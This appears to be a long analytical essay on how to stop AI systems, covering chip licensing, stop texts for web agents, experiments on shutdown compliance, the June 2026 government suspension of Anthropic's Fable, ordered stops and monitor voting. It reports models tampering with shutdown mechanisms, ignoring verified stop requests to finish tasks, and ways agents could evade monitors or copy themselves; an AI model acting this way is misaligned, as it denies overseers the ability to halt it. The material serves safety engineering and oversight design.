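Ansari rates 20 hardware measures by readiness. Cloud providers already routinely suspend customers' accounts or refuse to supply chips. These measures don't reach computers that an organisation owns, and a customer can avoid them by moving to a provider in another country. Export controls and physical inspections of data centres are also possible now. Embedded off-switches and remote disabling still need research and development, and a system that requires several parties to approve a training run cryptographically is speculative.

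Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread enough. Useful coverage would therefore arrive about five and a half to eight years after the work begins. Even then, older chips would keep running without permission.

A weaker version, which puts the licence check in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, could arrive sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes this approach and estimates that existing chips with suitable security features could support it within a year. The H100 appears to have those features, according to the paper. Petrie warns that firmware could be vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack on a single point of failure, so he spreads the check across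 thousands of blocks.

An expired licence may not stop a chip completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password for a set amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or works at reduced capacity. In one scheme that Ansari describes, the chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance. This would make training a large model impractical, but an agent could still run slowly. Even this agent could do damage, because a deletion needs only one command.

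Many hardware proposals focus on training because it usually takes a large, power-hungry cluster that inspectors can find. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Training is also becoming easier to spread out. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents over ordinary internet connections, leaving no single point where a regulator could stop the training.

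### Weights, schedules and messages already sent

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall or patch the copies. For example, the open model Qwen 3.8 27B has about 27 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 54 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. If the developer closed its own service, every downloaded copy would work as before.

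Stolen weights present the same problem, except that the developer may not know a copy exists. The remaining stopping points are the machine running the copy, its power supply and its chips. An embedded off-switch could stop a copy that nobody had located, if the copy ran on licensed chips and the authoriser refused to renew their licences. But because the switch acts on the chip, it would also stop every other program running there.

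An agent can also leave behind programs that no longer need a model, such as the nightly email script in the earlier example, which the operating system starts at a set time. To stop these programs, the operator needs a record of what the agent scheduled and on which machine. A harness can keep this record if every scheduling request passes through it, but it may miss a task that a script created on its own.

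Messages are harder to stop because they leave the operator's systems. Closing a purchasing agent's session doesn't cancel an order it has already sent to a supplier. If the agent has given instructions to a second agent, the second may continue after the first stops. The operator has to contact each recipient, some of whom may already have acted.

Operators can gain time by delaying actions that are hard to reverse. If payments were held for ten minutes, a stop would also block any payment from the previous ten minutes. But a customer-service agent wouldn't be useful if it held every reply that long, so operators would have to reserve the delay for riskier actions.

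### Agents that someone else runs

A website's owner can't close the session of an agent that someone else runs. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether the owner could stop such an agent by placing text on a web page. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, uses 550 attack prompts in eight categories to give web agents harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data or searching for security flaws. The stopping text is on the second page each agent visits, so any agent that hasn't already refused the task will see it. The results therefore measure how often agents comply with the text once they see it, and don't account for agents that would never come across it in practice.

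The two most effective kinds of text were a command written by a person and a passage that an algorithm had chosen from many candidates. On average, each immediately stopped slightly under half of the agents that reached it. Results varied widely between models. Averaged over all the texts, GPT-5.2 halted in 46% of the cases where it reached one, and Gemma4 in only 9%. The texts also worked less well when the agent had instructions to ignore them, which a malicious operator could easily supply.

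The stopping texts also stopped harmless agents, so a site owner who used them would block many legitimate tasks. GPT-5.2 completed 79% of its harmless tasks when the pages had no stopping text, but only 22% with the algorithm's passage and less than 1% with the handwritten command. Lee and colleagues ran each combination once and tested harmless tasks on a single model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is too large to be a minor side effect.

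The owner has better tools against an unknown agent, such as refusing its connection or revoking the key it is using. These work whether or not the agent cooperates. Hugging Face, for instance, stopped the July 2026 intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. But these controls protect only the owner's systems, and the agent can still attack other sites.

### When the system can act on its own stop

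Unlike a short circuit that trips a breaker, an AI agent with the right permissions could change the settings of the mechanism meant to stop it or persuade an operator to leave it running. It might have a reason to, because it can't finish a task after someone shuts it down. This reason applies to almost any goal, even if the agent doesn't want to survive for its own sake.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The mechanism was inside the environment where the agent was working, so the experiment shows that some models will interfere with a stop they can reach, but not that they could defeat one outside that environment.

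*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and rates the evidence as weakly plausible. One study tested 16 models in acute crises where they could preserve their goals only by taking a harmful action. The models sometimes justified that action by its value to their organisation, so they may have been trying to solve the scenario's problem rather than to survive. Neither study tested slower strategies, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources.

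Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, removed the harmful instructions and always gave the agent a safe way to resolve the situation. They tested 21 agents and found misaligned behaviour across models. But resisting shutdown was only one of five motives in their scenarios, and the test counted actions such as deception or privacy violations, so the overall result doesn't show how often an agent would disobey a request to stop.

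Biyani and colleagues measured this more directly by inserting a stop request into ordinary programming work. They tested seven models at different points in benchmark tasks and in recorded sessions with real developers, across 63,000 trials. The models could check the request's digital signature to confirm that it came from an authorised operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the developer sessions. Non-compliance included refusing, postponing the stop and continuing with the task.

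The signature check made a large difference for some models. The table gives results from Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the highest overall rate. The last column covers tests in which the researchers hid an unauthorised stop request in a file or query result, and the correct response was to ignore it.

| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without the check | Stopped for a hidden false request |
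|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature, a model can't verify that a request to stop is genuine. Gemini usually stopped for both genuine and false requests, while Qwen ignored all the false ones and almost half the genuine ones. There is a trade-off between obeying false requests and missing genuine ones, so some of the apparent resistance may have been reasonable caution about an unverified message.

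In the developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature, so caution doesn't explain every case. Some models responded that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When Kimi was told to stop because it had used 95% of its token budget, it treated this as a reason to hurry and apply its fix before the budget ran out.

A low rate can still matter when many agents run at once. If 1,200 agents each had a 3.6% chance of ignoring a request to stop, about 43 would continue on average. If the rate were 0.1% and the agents responded independently, the chance that all of them would stop would be $0.999^{1200} \approx 0.30$. Copies of one model may respond alike, which would raise both the chance that they all stop and the chance that many continue.

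In the experiment, the researchers blocked the models' commands, so a reply agreeing to stop doesn't show that the model would have stopped. The tests covered programming work and goals given in the models' instructions, and a model with a harmful goal from training might resist more. Some models might also have behaved better because they recognised the test. Outside AI judges found the developer sessions less like evaluations than the benchmark tasks, though the stop request made the sessions look more artificial.

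### Controls the agent cannot alter

These experiments don't establish how often a future agent would resist, but the harness can stop an agent whether or not it agrees, by no longer running the model's tool calls. It may still be useful to ask first, because a cooperative agent can save its work. The harness should then end the session after a fixed time, whatever the reply.

Stopping an agent through its harness works only if the agent can't change the harness, restart itself elsewhere or issue itself new credentials. Many coding agents run on a developer's computer under the developer's user account. Without a sandbox, they can often change any file the developer can, including the harness's settings. The stop should therefore run under a separate account or on another machine, with credentials the agent can't read.

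These credentials can also work like Petrie's deadman's switch. Suppose a separate service gives an agent 15-minute credentials and renews them only while a monitor is running and reports no alarm. If the agent disables the monitor, it loses access within 15 minutes. The same tampering would prevent the stop if the stop depended on the monitor raising an alarm. However, a fault in the monitor or the renewal service would also cut off agents that were behaving well.

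This arrangement doesn't prevent an agent from persuading the people who control it. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would appear fully compliant in their test. An automatic trigger can act without the operator's agreement, but someone still has to decide whether to turn the agent back on, and may consult the agent first.

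## What else stops when an AI service is stopped

A stop can work as intended and still do harm, because it also halts everything else that depends on the same stopping point. In a power grid, for example, the breakers at the edges of each zone determine how selectively equipment can be disconnected. If no breaker separates two pieces of equipment, no relay setting can disconnect one and leave the other in service.

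A stop on an AI system also can't be narrower than the divisions already built into the system. Suppose a company runs 40 agents that all log in to its customer database with one password. If one agent misbehaves, the company can revoke its database access only by changing the password, which cuts off the other 39 as well. The company could cut off just that agent if it had given each one a separate password beforehand.

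### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government's order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was wider because a division was missing. Anthropic released both products on 9 June. On 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the events of 12 June from unnamed sources, whose accounts conflict. An official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat.

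The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so the 90-minute deadline came before the formal order. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., roughly four and a half hours after the order arrived.

The directive barred foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company withdrew both products from everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A payment card or network address may suggest a customer's location, but not their nationality. Many requests also come from software, and the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that foreign employees could reach the models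 indirectly through internal tools and agents. Even if Anthropic had known every account holder's nationality, it would not have known who was behind each request.

In the letter ordering the suspension, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified it by saying that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. An administration official says in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic knew someone could bypass the safeguards and released the model anyway. Another person familiar with the government's thinking says the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

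Anthropic said the bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that it found only a few minor vulnerabilities. The company argued that recalling models on such evidence would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. It later tested eight other models, including some much less capable ones, and all eight could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report at the company's invitation, also thought the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

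If those tests are right, the report was weak evidence that Fable gave attackers anything new. It was still evidence of a gap in the safeguards, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a much broader bypass. But the order restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who would exploit such a gap. It cut off a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's office but did not restrict an American criminal. The order's legal basis was also uncertain. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had previously advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

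Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian developers, sued the US government on 23 June. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". As a plaintiff, Legion had reason to stress its losses, and Anthropic's older models were available throughout. Legion's Canadian staff would have lost access even if the stop had been perfectly selective, so only the loss to its American staff resulted from the stop not being selective. The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that used it to defend their networks.

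### A narrower restriction

On 26 June, the government let Mythos 5 return to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic could check whether an account belonged to a listed organisation but could not check a user's nationality. A list was much less useful for Fable, a product for the general public, and Fable remained unavailable.

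The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the kind of request in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic could therefore restrict one kind of request and keep the rest of the service running for everyone.

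The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase, so it is hard to judge how much users lost. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and doesn't measure how often a new one would succeed.

It isn't clear how much the classifier influenced the government's decision. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which refers to Anthropic's promises to address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Still, if the classifier had existed on 12 June, officials could have asked Anthropic to switch it on. Instead, Anthropic had to build it while nobody outside the company could use Fable.

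### Why a plant shuts down in order

Some systems are dangerous to halt suddenly, even for a moment. Perez observes that in a process plant an abrupt stop can cause the release it was supposed to prevent. For example, a chemical reaction that gives off heat may run in a vessel with one pump feeding in ingredients and another circulating cooling water. If an operator cuts all the power, both pumps stop, but the ingredients already in the vessel keep reacting. If they warm by 2°C a minute, a vessel at 80°C will reach a limit of 120°C in 20 minutes, or sooner, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter.

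The operator should close the feed first, keep the cooling and stirring on until the reaction dies down, and only then switch off the rest. The halted system reaches a safe state, in which it does no further harm, when the vessel is cool and its feed is closed, not merely when the power is off.

A plant also has several layers of protection in case this sequence fails. The ordinary controller keeps the temperature in range. If the temperature drifts, an alarm calls an operator, and if the operator doesn't act in time, a separate safety system closes the feed. If the pressure continues to rise, a relief valve opens mechanically. A wall around the vessel can hold whatever spills. The later layers generally cost more to use, since an open relief valve may ruin the batch. However, the valve and the wall work without electricity.

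IEC 60204-1, an international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories that describe how suddenly a stop acts. The standard does not cover AI agents, but the last column of the table applies the categories to one.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Example | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its moving parts lose power immediately | A saw blade coasts to a halt | The operator ends the process and revokes its credentials at once |
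| 1 | It stops under power, then loses power | A motor brakes the blade, then switches off | The harness brings the work to a safe state, then revokes the credentials |
| 2 | It stops under power and stays powered | A robot arm holds a heavy part in place | The harness pauses the agent, which keeps its session and credentials |

The standard allows categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, but not category 2, because a machine that still has power could move again. Similarly, a pause is suitable when an agent is waiting for a person's approval, but not when the operator suspects the agent of working against its instructions.

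The comparison with machines holds only if ordinary software carries out the ordered stop, because a model might continue its task instead, as some did in Biyani and colleagues' experiments.

### An agent halted halfway through a database migration

Suppose an agent is moving a million customer records from an old database to a new one, in 100 batches of 10,000. For each batch, it marks the customers as "moving", which prevents changes to their accounts. It then copies their records in a single transaction, which the database applies completely or not at all. Finally, it directs the company's website to the new copies and removes the mark. The old copies stay in place until all the batches are done.

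The agent has completed 40 batches and copied 6,000 records of the next one when a monitor raises an alarm. If the operator kills the process, the database will reverse those 6,000 copies when it detects the lost connection. But the agent had already made the "moving" mark as a separate change, so the mark remains, and 10,000 customers can't change their accounts until someone works out why.

An ordered stop would proceed as follows:

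1. **Refuse new work.** The harness rejects every further tool call from the agent and switches off its scheduled jobs and automatic restarts.
2. **Finish or reverse open transactions.** A recovery script, which the company has written and tested beforehand, reverses the unfinished copying and removes the mark. Finishing the batch would be quicker if it were nearly done, but the company would then depend on work that it has reason to doubt. If the script takes longer than 60 seconds, the harness moves on without it.
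3. **Revoke credentials.** The company cancels the agent's database password and closes its open connections, which could otherwise outlast the password.
4. **Preserve logs.** The harness copies the agent's transcript, its commands and the database's own log to storage that the agent can't change. It does this before deleting the agent's sandbox, which may hold the only copy of some files.
5. **Hand over.** A named person receives a list of what is where: 40 batches in the new database, 60 in the old one and none in between. That person decides whether to resume the migration or undo it.

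The website can now run on both databases for as long as necessary, so the migration can safely stay unfinished. This is possible only because the company designed the website to work with a half-finished migration. If the website could use only one database at a time, the company would have to move 40 batches back, which would take two hours at three minutes each. It would also have to carry over any changes customers had made since.

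The weakness of the third step is that a program the agent launched earlier can keep using the agent's password until the company revokes it, even though the harness refuses new tool calls from the start. A nine-second deletion like the one in April could finish several times over during that sixty-second delay. The company can avoid the delay by giving the recovery script its own credentials and revoking the agent's first. If it has no such script and suspects sabotage, it should choose a category 0 stop and repair the damage afterwards, because freezing ten thousand customers' accounts does much less harm than losing a database.

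### Measures short of a full halt

An operator can also throttle a system, reducing what it does without stopping it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, lists throttling alongside suspension and shutdown, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

| Measure | What users lose | How soon it can start | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Speed | At once | Harm that takes only a few actions |
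| Removing one capability | That capability, and harmless requests that resemble it | At once if the control exists, perhaps weeks if not | Other ways to get the same result |
| Falling back to an older model | Quality, and perhaps some tools | Minutes, if the operator has prepared | Flaws that the older model shares |
| Full halt | The whole service | At once | Copies elsewhere and programs already running |

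Throttling gives people time to decide. If an agent takes 100 actions a minute and a reviewer needs ten minutes, the agent will take 1,000 actions before the reviewer decides. Throttled to one action a minute, it will take only ten actions. This helps a lot if the agent is sending fraudulent emails one by one, but hardly at all if its next action would delete the database.

Removing one capability disrupts users less than stopping the whole service, but it works only if the operator knows which capability is dangerous and has found every route to it. For example, an agent without a deletion tool can still delete files if it has access to a command line.

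How much a fallback reduces the danger depends on the reason for the stop. In the June case, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable had found in Amazon's report, so moving every user to Opus 4.8 would have achieved very little if officials were worried about that behaviour. The move would have removed most of the danger if they were worried that a wider bypass would release the underlying model's stronger hacking abilities, which Opus 4.8 doesn't have.

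A simple calculation can help an operator choose. Let $p$ be the chance that an alarm is genuine, $H$ the harm if nobody acts, and $r$ the share of that harm that would still occur under the graded measure. Let $\Delta C$ be the extra cost of a full halt. If the full halt would prevent all of the harm, it is the better choice when

$$p \, r \, H > \Delta C.$$

Suppose the harm would be $10 million, throttling would let a tenth of it through, and a full halt would cost $50,000 more than throttling. The operator should then halt the system if the alarm has more than a 5% chance of being genuine. If the agent could do all the damage with one command, throttling would prevent almost nothing, so $r$ would be close to 1 and the threshold would fall to about 0.5%. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million sessions a day, about 1% of flagged sessions were dangerous. With these figures,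 the operator should throttle flagged sessions if the harm would build up slowly and halt them if it could happen in a single step.

The calculation treats $r$ as fixed, which may be wrong for an agent that responds to the measure. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as groups of agents that interact too fast for people to follow. For an AI system that deliberately undermines human control, he recommends a planned series of escalating measures, each of which someone must authorise. Escalating in steps reduces the risk of a drastic mistake, but a capable agent might treat the first mild step as a warning and use the time before the next to copy itself or create new credentials. An operator who suspects an agent of this should therefore cut off its ways of spreading first, even if the rest of the response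 is gradual.

### Services that depend on the model

A business that has built a model into its own products needs a way to continue without it. Many don't know how much a shutdown would affect them. A program may request a model by a general name, such as one that refers to the provider's latest version, so the business can end up depending on a new model without anyone choosing it. The National Law Review advises companies to check these names, the rules that route requests, and how their software behaves when a model is unavailable.

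Switching automatically to another model isn't always safe. Gartner, a consultancy, told companies affected by the June suspension not to depend on Anthropic's automatic fallback, and to pause work that couldn't tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour. For example, an agent's instructions may work well with one model, but a replacement model following them may misread a tool's format and send the wrong amount to a supplier. The harm is much smaller if a chat service gives slightly worse answers for two weeks.

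Capacity can also be a problem if many businesses switch at once. Suppose one model handles 60% of all requests and two rivals handle 20% each, and each rival can take a quarter more than it does now. Together they can absorb another 10% of all requests, only a sixth of what the first model handled. The 2003 blackout spread in a similar way, as each failed line shifted its load onto the others. An older model from the same developer may be a better fallback because the developer can run it on the halted model's chips, but this would not help if the developer's whole service had to stop.

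Preparing a fallback takes time and money, but it can also make operators more willing to use the stop. They may hesitate to halt a service that hospitals and banks depend on, even when they should. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. A fallback also makes a halt easier to justify in the calculation above. If a tested fallback reduces the extra cost of a full halt from $50,000 to $10,000, the halt is justified when the alarm has a 1% chance of being genuine, instead of 5%.

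The June suspension only partly supports this argument. The government imposed a very damaging stop within about a day of Amazon's call, so the prospect of large losses doesn't always prevent one. But most of the losses fell on Anthropic and its customers, not on the officials who made the decision. Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A developer that receives an alarm from its own monitor is usually in Anthropic's position, because it bears losses from any stop it orders.

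Making a service less disruptive to stop may also lead to more false trips. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if someone triggered it too aggressively or without clear standards. A fallback reduces the harm from each false trip, but the total harm could still rise if operators began to halt services on very weak evidence.

An untested fallback could make matters worse, because an operator might stop the service believing that customers were protected. Stopping mechanisms often go untested too. In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in a high figure. A business can test its fallback by sending it a small share of ordinary requests each week and comparing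 the results, then occasionally switching everything over for an hour at a quiet time. The full switch is likely to reveal unlisted tools that depend on the halted model.

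## How overlapping layers of protection interfere with each other

An operator who doesn't fully trust one monitor can add a second, but must then decide what happens when only one of them detects a problem. If either monitor can stop the agent alone, harm gets through only when both miss it, but a false alarm from either one stops the agent unnecessarily. Requiring both to trigger makes these false trips rarer and missed trips more common. Engineers call this way of combining the monitors' outputs voting, and they call each sensor with its own trigger a channel.

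### How voting changes the error rates

Suppose each channel misses a harmful action with probability $p = 0.1$ and trips on a harmless one with probability $q = 0.01$, and the channels make their mistakes independently. If one vote out of two is enough for a stop, then

- missed-trip rate $= p^2 = 0.01$
- false-trip rate $= 1-(1-q)^2 = 0.0199$

If two channels must both vote for a stop, a miss by either one lets the harm through. With three channels and a majority vote, the harm gets through only if at least two miss. If each channel misses independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $3p^2(1-p)+p^3$. The same formula gives the probability of a false stop when $p$ is replaced by $q$, the probability that a channel independently trips when it shouldn't.

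| Votes needed for a stop | Missed trips | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| One of two | 0.01 | 0.0199 |
| Two of two | 0.19 | 0.0001 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.0003 |

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Acting on the majority vote of three channels reduces both, but the operator has to pay for two more channels.

The best arrangement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If one action in a thousand is harmful, switching from two-of-three to one-of-two prevents 0.000018 misses per action and adds about 0.0196 false trips. The switch is worthwhile only if a missed trip does at least about 1,100 times as much harm as a false one. Losing a customer database might easily be that harmful, but losing a folder of build files would not be.

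AI systems already use both kinds of voting, though usually not under that name. Claude Code's auto mode uses two-of-two voting, because a slower check has to confirm what the fast filter flags. Adding the slower check reduced false trips and increased misses, as the arithmetic predicts. The opposite rule applies in a harness that runs each command past several checks, any of which can refuse it. With five independent checks at a false-trip rate of 1% each, the harness would block almost 5% of harmless commands.

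### When one cause disables several monitors

These figures assume independent mistakes, and monitors seldom make them. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several supposedly separate layers of protection. A simple way to include this is to assume that a fraction $\beta$ of each channel's misses have a cause that affects all the channels, and that the rest are independent. For one-of-two voting, the missed-trip rate is then roughly

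$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

If 20% of misses are shared, the chance that both layers miss is $0.02 + 0.08^2 \approx 0.026$, more than two and a half times the 0.01 in the table. The two-of-three miss rate rises from 0.028 to about 0.038.

Adding more channels of the same kind hardly helps. If one vote is still enough to trigger a stop, a third channel lowers the rate from 0.026 to 0.0205, and adding more copies can't bring it below 0.02. The operator would do better to replace the second channel with a different kind that shares only 5% of its misses with the first, which would lower the rate to about 0.014.

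Two AI monitors built on the same model are likely to miss many of the same things. If one copy doesn't recognise an unfamiliar tool as a way to delete files, the other probably won't either. Text an attacker writes to mislead one copy may well mislead both. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also share the misunderstanding that led the agent to act.

Monitors built on different models can still fail together if they read the same log. In Beno's test with shortened actions, each of the ten models missed about 35% of the hazards. If their misses had been independent, two models together would have missed only about 12%, but all ten lacked the same text. A shared setting can also make safeguards fail together. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one setting disabled both the classifiers and their logging.

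An operator can estimate the shared fraction by running two monitors on the same attacks. If each monitor misses 100 out of 1,000 attacks, they would both miss about 10 of the same attacks if their misses were independent, and 26 if the shared fraction were 20%, as in the example. The estimate holds only for attacks like those in the test. An attacker who looks for a weakness in both monitors could make nearly all the misses shared.

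### Layers that work separately but not together

Protective layers can also interfere with each other even when each one works. The builder may put them in the wrong order, as when Claude Code's standing permissions would have let a dangerous command run before the classifier checked it. The order also matters during a stop. Suppose a security team's software revokes a password as soon as it detects an intrusion, and the recovery script for a half-finished database migration uses the same password. The script then fails, and thousands of customers' accounts stay frozen.

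One layer of protection can keep evidence from reaching another. Anthropic's second stage of review did this when it failed to forward the flags for Mythos Preview's two mass deletions. An effective first layer can cause the same problem. For example, if an attacker makes 30 attempts to steal data and a filter blocks 28 without recording them, a monitor that looks for patterns across requests has only two attempts to examine, and they may look like accidents.

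Automatic restart can undo a stop. Suppose a monitor ends an agent's process after 30 suspicious actions, and the cluster's job manager treats this as a crash and starts the agent again. If the monitor resets its count each time, the agent will have taken 600 suspicious actions after 20 runs, even though the logs will list 20 successful stops.

In an alarm flood, one event sets off so many alarms that people can't find the important one. If 1,000 agents lost access to a shared database and began retrying, and three monitors each flagged every agent, staff would receive 3,000 alarms within about a minute. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 250 hours, and staff could easily miss an alarm about a real attack that happened during that minute. Even Anthropic's ordinary volume of flags was far more than its researchers could read in full. Extra monitors make a flood worse unless they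 combine alarms that have the same cause.

### Stock-market halts on 24 August 2015

Stock exchanges have used layers of automatic stops long enough for several of these problems to appear. In the United States, a market-wide halt stops trading in all shares when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls too far below its previous close. The exchanges adopted such halts after the crash of October 1987, when several markets had stopped trading without coordination. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the halt lasts 15 minutes after a fall of 7% or 13%, and the rest of the day after a fall of 20%. The shorter halts do not apply near the end of the day. A separate mechanism, called limit up-limit down, pauses trading in a single share or fund for a few minutes if its price moves too quickly in either direction.

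On the morning of 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds more than a thousand times, but they never halted the whole market. The summary of the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, reports that the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 was down 7.8% by 9:35, five minutes after the market opened. The index itself never fell by more than 5.2%, so it didn't reach the 7% drop that triggers a market-wide halt.

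The difference probably came from old prices in the index, which normally uses each share's latest price on its main exchange. The New York Stock Exchange opens trading in some shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38% of the index companies listed there. For the others, the index still used Friday's closing prices. If half the index by value has fallen 8% and the other half is still at Friday's prices, the index shows a fall of 4%.

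According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, safeguards against a catastrophic sell-off caused the late openings. One layer of protection therefore kept another from detecting the fall. It isn't clear that a market-wide halt would have helped, because the fund had recovered past its opening price by 9:40. A halt would have kept some people from selling near the bottom, but it might also have delayed the recovery.

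Of the 1,278 single-stock halts the SEC counted, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this reliably when many of the shares are halted or haven't opened, so halts in the shares can push the fund's price away from the basket's value and trigger a halt in the fund.

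*The ETF Stress Test of August 24, 2015*, a comment letter to the SEC, describes a fund that the exchange halted at least five times in half an hour, with only 15 to 32 seconds of trading after some of the reopenings. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, found that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows, so the mechanism meant to slow a fall also slowed the recovery.

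Interference between the layers was not the only cause. Nadig notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 traded at as large a discount as one tracking the S&P 500, although none of the stocks it held depended on the New York opening. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that 302 of 1,569 exchange-traded funds had a trading pause. They linked the price swings to a surge in trading volume and a loss of liquidity, meaning few people were willing to take the other side of a trade. The late openings may have made this worse, but heavy selling with few buyers would have caused large price swings anyway.

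ICI, the American fund industry's trade body, argued that the halts had worked and that the problems came from restarting trading, because each exchange had its own reopening rules. ICI had an interest in clearing the funds of blame, but the exchanges seem to have accepted part of the criticism. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reports that they moved towards common rules a year later, after inconsistent responses had made the day's disruption worse.

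### China's breaker and the rush ahead of a known threshold

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016 and abandoned it after four trading days. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. According to *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. on 4 January and the 7% threshold at 1:33, about six minutes after trading had resumed. On 7 January it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so the market was open for only about 13 minutes that day.

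Many people blamed what economists call the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt and need to sell may hurry to do so before they get stuck, and their selling triggers the halt. Reaching the first threshold may also make reaching the second more likely. Once the index had fallen 5%, a further drop of two percentage points would close the market until the next day, and traders had 15 minutes to consider this.

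Jian and colleagues tested the idea with second-by-second records of trading in index futures, which are contracts on the future level of the index. As the index approached a threshold, sudden price jumps became significantly more likely, and demand for immediate trades rose while the supply of offers stayed about the same. In a control period without the breaker, when the index also fell far enough to have triggered a halt, the distance to the threshold had no significant effect on jumps. This is fairly good evidence of a magnet effect, but it all comes from the four days when China had the rule. The study found no increase in ordinary volatility or in the chance of a further small fall.

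Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found more support for this effect in a mathematical model and in market data. In their model, volatility rises sharply as a halt approaches. They agree with Jian and colleagues that the effect exists but disagree about its form. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the Chinese halts delayed the market's adjustment to new information and contributed to volatility.

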